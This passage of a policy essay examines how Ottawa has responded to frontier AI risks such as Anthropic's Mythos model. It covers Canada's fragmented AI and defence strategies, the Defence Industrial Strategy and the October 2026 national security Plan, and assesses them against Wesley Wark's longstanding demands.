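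A week later Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, said that Canada's institutions and security systems could withstand any threat from Mythos. Osman and Hemmadi (2026) also reported in *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says* that he had had a "very productive dialogue" with Anthropic. The next day Raquel Dancho, the Conservative industry critic, said she was glad he seemed to be taking the matter seriously, but that Canada still lacked the updated laws and frameworks to cope, according to Osman (2026) in *Canada is vulnerable to Anthropic’s Mythos, says Conservative industry critic*.

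Jon Ferguson of the Canadian Internet Registration Authority, which runs the .ca domain, was sceptical that Mythos was as powerful as people said. In BetaKit's *Why the threat of Anthropic’s Mythos demonstrates the need for sovereign AI*, he worried more that only large technology companies would have such tools. BISI, however, reported that evaluations of the model inside and outside Anthropic had indicated a marked increase in cyber capability.

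On 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, Anthropic expanded the program from about 50 organizations to about 200. Reevely and Osman (2026), in *Anthropic gives Canada’s national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model*, reported that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security was among the new participants. By then the earlier participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Tech Newsday's *Canada gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI through Project Glasswing*. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months. On 9 June it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with extra safeguards, so the Cyber Centre had about a week's head start on the public.

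A threat assessment might not have helped much, because Ottawa already had one for cyber security. CSE published its *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025–2026* in 2024, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite it on how AI helps criminals and state-backed attackers. The general danger was known, and no assessment would have predicted this model or its release date.

A wider assessment, covering all departments, might still have helped by ranking the systems whose failure would hurt Canadians most, so that officials knew in April where to start. With thresholds of the kind the workshop's participants wanted, an announcement like Anthropic's could have triggered a response that departments had already agreed on. Canadians would also have had an independent judgement to compare with Solomon's assurance, which he gave seven weeks before the Cyber Centre got the model. He may have had classified advice,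 but in public he cited talks with the model's developer.

With a good assessment, Ottawa could have foreseen that Canada would depend on Anthropic and Washington for access to the model. It could then have tried to negotiate guaranteed access for the Cyber Centre beforehand, though Anthropic answers to Washington. An assessment alone would not have got Canada the model any sooner, because Anthropic decided who got access and the White House had reportedly blocked an earlier attempt to add 70 companies, citing security concerns. Nor would it have addressed Dancho's complaint, which was about outdated laws.

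## How Ottawa responded, from 2022 to the strategy of October 2026

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau received Shull and Wark's report, with a letter from the two men, in March 2022, four years before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. PCO later advised him on how to answer. PCO's advice and what the government did afterwards are a fair test of Wark's complaint that Ottawa is slow and fragmented.

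### From a memo to a promise

The federal inquiry into foreign interference made the advice public in August 2024. In the Privy Council Office's *Memorandum for the Prime Minister* (2024), Jody Thomas, then the NSIA, told Trudeau that several of the recommendations deserved more study. Her officials mostly discussed laws and government machinery. They noted that CSIS, like Shull and Wark, wanted Parliament to update the CSIS Act, and that Trudeau had already asked two ministers for more intelligence sharing. They cautioned that a cabinet-level security body under the prime minister would have "larger machinery implications". They also listed work already under way, including a coming review of security legislation and a cabinet paper on hostile acts by foreign states.

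The officials made no specific comment on the main recommendation, a new national security strategy. They asked Trudeau only to sign a letter of reply. This fits the order in which Ottawa acted, with machinery and laws first and the strategy last. But it doesn't show that nobody at PCO was considering a strategy, because a memo about correspondence is an unlikely place for a major decision.

In July 2023 Trudeau created a National Security Council, a cabinet committee that he chaired. Shull and Wark had asked for both a cabinet committee and a separate council, and Trudeau in effect created the committee and gave it the council's name. In June 2024 Parliament passed a law on foreign interference that also updated the CSIS Act. The council and the law both came within about two years of the memo, which is reasonably quick for Ottawa.

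The strategy took much longer. In April 2024 the government published a new defence policy, *Our North, Strong and Free*, which listed "accelerating advances in technology" among the trends affecting Canada's security. In the policy, the government also promised a national security strategy every four years. The first came out thirty months later, in October 2026. Lagassé compares the wait to Zeno's paradox, in which a runner who must always cover half the remaining distance never arrives.

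Some of that delay is easy to excuse. Trudeau left office in March 2025, an election followed in April, and Trump's talk of annexation had by then upset most of what a Canadian strategy would have assumed about the United States. But Carney still took more than nineteen months to publish his strategy, whereas Paul Martin's government published a longer document in 2004, less than five months after he became prime minister. So Wark's charge of slowness holds up well for the strategy itself.

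### One technology, several strategies

While the government was not publishing a national security strategy, it published several narrower ones that dealt with AI.

National Defence and the Canadian Armed Forces issued their first AI strategy in 2024. *Militarizing AI*, a CIGI commentary by Simpson, Paquette and colleagues, describes the strategy's five lines of effort. The department would use AI in military operations and office work, change its organization to make that easier, keep the systems ethical and trustworthy, train and recruit people, and find outside partners. The department opened an AI centre in July 2024.

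The army, the air force and the special forces command also put out guidance that covers AI, each with its own concerns. The army, for example, wanted AI to keep soldiers from being overloaded with information. The department also has a data strategy and a digital modernization plan, which bring the total to six documents, including the AI strategy. Simpson and colleagues think the AI strategy broadly fits with the others. They cite critics who blame the military's trouble in adopting AI on its structure, history and culture more than on the technology, and another document will not change those.

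They are more worried about the gap between the military and everyone else. Commercial, social and university research goals drive Canada's national AI policy, they write, and the military side is too often an "isolated and insulated afterthought". CSE also has its own AI strategy. That is sensible for an agency that must both use AI on large amounts of intelligence and defend against others' use of it, but it adds another document to reconcile with the rest.

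The national AI strategy of June 2026, *AI for All*, was an opportunity to do some of that reconciling. One critical reading is that the government left security out and wrote about adoption, skills and companies. The other is that it described an industrial plan in the language of security, such as sovereignty and exposure. Devlen's criticism that the strategy's idea of exposure stops at data centres and supply chains fits the second reading better, because it assumes the strategy has such an idea. The remedy depends on which reading is right. Another department can add security if it is missing, but if officials believe that buying Canadian computing power has already dealt with security, somebody first has to persuade them that it hasn't.

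### The Defence Industrial Strategy

Carney launched the Defence Industrial Strategy on 17 February 2026. Queen's University's page *Canada's new defence industrial strategy* describes it as an investment of more than half a trillion dollars over a decade. Lagassé, one of the experts responding in The Walrus' *Canada’s New Defence Strategy Is Bold and Unprecedented. Will It Work?* (2026), quotes the government's breakdown of C$180 billion for procurement, C$290 billion for infrastructure and C$125 billion in "downstream economic activity". The last item is business that the government expects to follow from the spending, and without it the total is less than half a trillion.

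Under *Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy*, departments should build in Canada where they can, produce with trusted allies as a second choice, and buy foreign equipment off the shelf only as a third. Within ten years, 70 percent of military purchases should go to Canadian firms. The strategy lists AI, along with cyber, quantum technology, robotics and drones, as an area where Canadian industry is already strong. The government also plans a research agency called BOREALIS, modelled on DARPA and much like the one the CIGI project's technology report recommended in 2021. Lynch and Deegan were still waiting for details of it in February.

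Two of the experts in The Walrus argued that Canadians can own or buy technology without controlling its upgrades, a problem that applies especially to AI. Ann Fitz-Gerald, who directs the Balsillie School, argued that the strategy underplays data and technical standards. Whoever holds the training data, the maintenance records and the rules for connecting systems can decide who gets to upgrade those systems, even if a Canadian firm owns the patents. Lagassé wrote that a foreign supplier doesn't need a secret "kill switch" if it controls the equipment's intellectual property, software upgrades and maintenance. A Canadian company that builds a military product on a rented American model would have the same weakness, and its sales would presumably still count towards the 70 percent.

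Wark's response was mostly favourable. He called the strategy "a message in a bottle" to the government itself, the public, allies and adversaries, and said that it was "more than ambitious". He wrote that if defence spending did drive economic growth, it would be the first time since the Second World War. He thought success depended on whether Canada could give up its "branch-plant status" with the United States and find export markets. His one specific request was for a major drone manufacturing hub, funded by the government and run by private companies, whereas the strategy promised only an innovation hub. He also returned to public consent, which he thought would require Canadians to see jobs and training from the spending and to accept that their sovereignty was truly at risk.

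Wark did not complain that the strategy had arrived before a national security strategy, although he had long been asking for one. The Walrus edited some of the responses for length, so he may have said more. Rigby did complain. He wanted a new defence policy within a broader national security strategy, and asked of the planned "sovereign capabilities", "what are they actually supporting?" Peter Jones, a former senior civil servant who teaches at the University of Ottawa, worried that Canada was "getting things backward", because countries usually decide what they want their armed forces to do before they announce what they will spend.

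### Fragmentation or a division of labour

Separate strategies can make sense because soldiers, codebreakers and hospital managers use AI for different things and need different rules. The strategies become a problem when they conflict and nobody decides between them, or when the government uses one to settle a question that belongs in another.

Jones gave an example of the latter. Canada had been considering whether to buy only American F-35 fighters or to add Swedish Gripens, which Saab had offered to produce in Canada. Jones thought the Defence Industrial Strategy had made a mixed fleet very hard to avoid, because it favours production in Canada with a foreign partner. If he was right, an industrial policy had largely determined which planes the air force would fly before the government had published an up-to-date account of what it wanted the air force to do.

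The government has a reasonable defence. Carney's office wrote in *Prime Minister Carney launches The Plan for a Stronger Canada* (2026), the official announcement of the October strategy, that the Plan's principles had guided foreign and domestic policy for the previous year and a half. Da Mota agrees, calling the Plan "an articulation of ongoing policy, not a pivot". Departments may therefore have shared a common view all along, and the order of publication would make them look more fragmented than they were.

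That would weaken the charge of fragmentation, but it would also make the Plan less useful as a strategy. Outsiders cannot check decisions against unpublished priorities. And if the Plan mainly describes choices the government had already made, it probably did little to guide them.

Wark's complaint about fragmentation is not simply that there are too many agencies, as his reaction to a CSIS report shows. In spring 2026 the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (2026) released its public report for 2025, and drew attention to its counterterrorism successes, its progress against foreign interference and its work preventing cyber intrusions by foreign states. Wark, in *CSIS*, an issue of his newsletter subtitled "same old, same old", proposed taking several jobs away from the agency:

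- A new agency would do screening.
- Another new agency, for economic intelligence, would review foreign investments and work closely with the finance, industry and foreign ministries.
- CSIS would leave cyber security altogether, to avoid duplication.
- The Integrated Threat Assessment Centre would close, and most of its analysts would go to Public Safety Canada.

This would leave Ottawa with one more agency. Wark is concerned about overlap and missing expertise, and he makes a good case on investment, writing that the government has no centre of expertise on economic intelligence.

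Closing the threat assessment centre is harder to reconcile with the rest of Wark's argument. The centre, which recently got its 2004 name back, was originally meant to combine what departments knew separately, so it would be an obvious choice to write the public threat assessment he wants. Public Safety could write one with the same analysts, but it is a policy department, and Wark has warned about putting intelligence too close to policymakers.

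### What is in the Plan

Carney launched *The Plan for a Stronger Canada* on 29 October 2026. It is only thirteen pages long, according to Trinh (2026), in *New national security strategy calls for worst-case scenario preparations including ‘war’*. The government promises in it to prepare for everything "up to and including war", and lists eight "Strategic Capabilities" that Canada must build and protect:

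1. emerging technologies
2. critical minerals
3. defence
4. energy
5. transport
6. medicines and biotechnology
7. a secure food supply
8. payment systems and investment

A footnote defines the first item, emerging technologies, as including "cloud and AI compute" (the data centres and chips that AI runs on), quantum computing, space-based communications and navigation, semiconductors and telecommunications. It covers the equipment behind AI but does not mention AI models or the people and tools needed to test them.

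Frontier AI comes up separately, as one of the challenges Canada has to withstand. To withstand them, the Privy Council Office wrote, the country needs reliable intelligence, space-based communications, secure telecommunications and data storage. These would help if a foreign supplier cut Canada off, but they would do much less for a hospital whose software a model like Mythos can break into. Nothing in the footnote would have given the Cyber Centre earlier access to Mythos. At the launch, Carney said that sovereignty now requires "secure access" to AI, among other technologies. Access is a more realistic goal than ownership for a country that builds no frontier models, but it depends on agreements with the companies and governments that do.

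The Plan does not appear to contain a threat assessment. The government lists frontier AI in the same sentence as great power rivalries, authoritarian aggression, climate change and pandemics, but does not estimate there how likely each threat is or how much harm it could do. Axworthy complains that climate change and pandemics appear only once each, so the government cannot have assessed those two elsewhere in the Plan. The government promises to be "transparent" with Canadians about how serious the threats are, so an assessment could still follow.

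The table compares what Wark, alone or with Shull, asked for with the situation in late 2026. Some of the changes came before the Plan or were made outside it.

| Demand | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A published national security strategy (Shull and Wark, 2021) | Met | The government published the Plan in October 2026 |
| A full review of security capabilities and laws (Shull and Wark, 2021) | Partly met | Parliament updated the CSIS Act, but Ottawa dealt with laws one at a time |
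| A cabinet committee chaired by the prime minister (Shull and Wark, 2021) | Met | Trudeau created the National Security Council in 2023 |
| A role for the NSIA set out in law (Shull and Wark, 2021) | Not met | Carney rearranged the post on his own authority in March 2026 |
| A public assessment of the threats (Wark) | Not met | The Plan names threats without weighing them |
| A Canadian strategy that treats the United States as a possible threat (Wark, 2025) | Partly met | The Plan puts sovereignty first and calls for a "clear-eyed" relationship, but goes no further |

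Ottawa has done best on the demands that a prime minister could meet with an announcement. The two it has not met, a law and a published assessment, would both constrain the government. The law would limit how a prime minister can rearrange the top security job, and the assessment would give critics something to judge the government's decisions against.

### Reactions, and the policies still to come

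Searches turn up no reaction to the Plan from Wark. Rigby discussed its timing, its priorities and how the United States might respond in a piece for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The Plan meets only part of what Wark asked for in February, because it supplies the broader strategy but leaves the defence policy for later.

Lagassé is fairly relaxed about the Plan's flexibility and thinks it was right to announce no money, because funding belongs in budgets. He reads "clear-eyed" as an admission that Washington does not always have Canada's interests at heart. He compares the United States to a muscular roommate who steals food when drunk. Canada can't move out, so it is putting a lock on the bedroom door. He also expects the promise of stronger defence intelligence to mean new legal powers.

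The drawback of that flexibility is that the Plan leaves open whether to buy the F-35, a question Jones thought the industrial strategy had nearly settled. Edison Stewart, a reader of Lagassé's newsletter, pointed out that the government wants both strategic autonomy and to be a "defence partner of choice" for the United States and NATO, so it could use the Plan to justify either choice.

Da Mota finds the same looseness in technology. He calls the Plan serious and clear in purpose, but objects that it never defines what sovereignty means for cloud services, AI computing, quantum technology or telecommunications. He wants a firm rule on what counts as a Canadian partner, one that would exclude companies majority-owned by a foreign parent. He thinks Canada should concentrate on areas where it is strong, such as AI for defence and quantum manufacturing, rather than try to build everything,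 so that allies depend on Canada for something too. This is a more practical aim than self-sufficiency, though a small supplier gains leverage only if its customers can't easily go elsewhere.

Much now depends on the five policies that are supposed to follow, on economic security, foreign policy, defence, public safety and intelligence. Lagassé expected them "soon-ish". A month after the launch, Gurski compared Ottawa to the revolutionaries in *Life of Brian* who put action on the agenda for their next meeting. The government has also promised to update the strategy at least every four years, according to Xinhua's *Canada unveils first national security strategy in over 20 years* (2026). A later prime minister could drop that promise, as Harper dropped Martin's policy.

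None of the five policies is about technology, even though emerging technologies come first among the eight capabilities. AI will probably be divided among the policies, with computing power under economic security, military systems under defence, criminal misuse under public safety and foreign models under intelligence. That could work if one minister or official has the authority to settle conflicts between the policies, but otherwise Ottawa will just have up to five more documents on AI.
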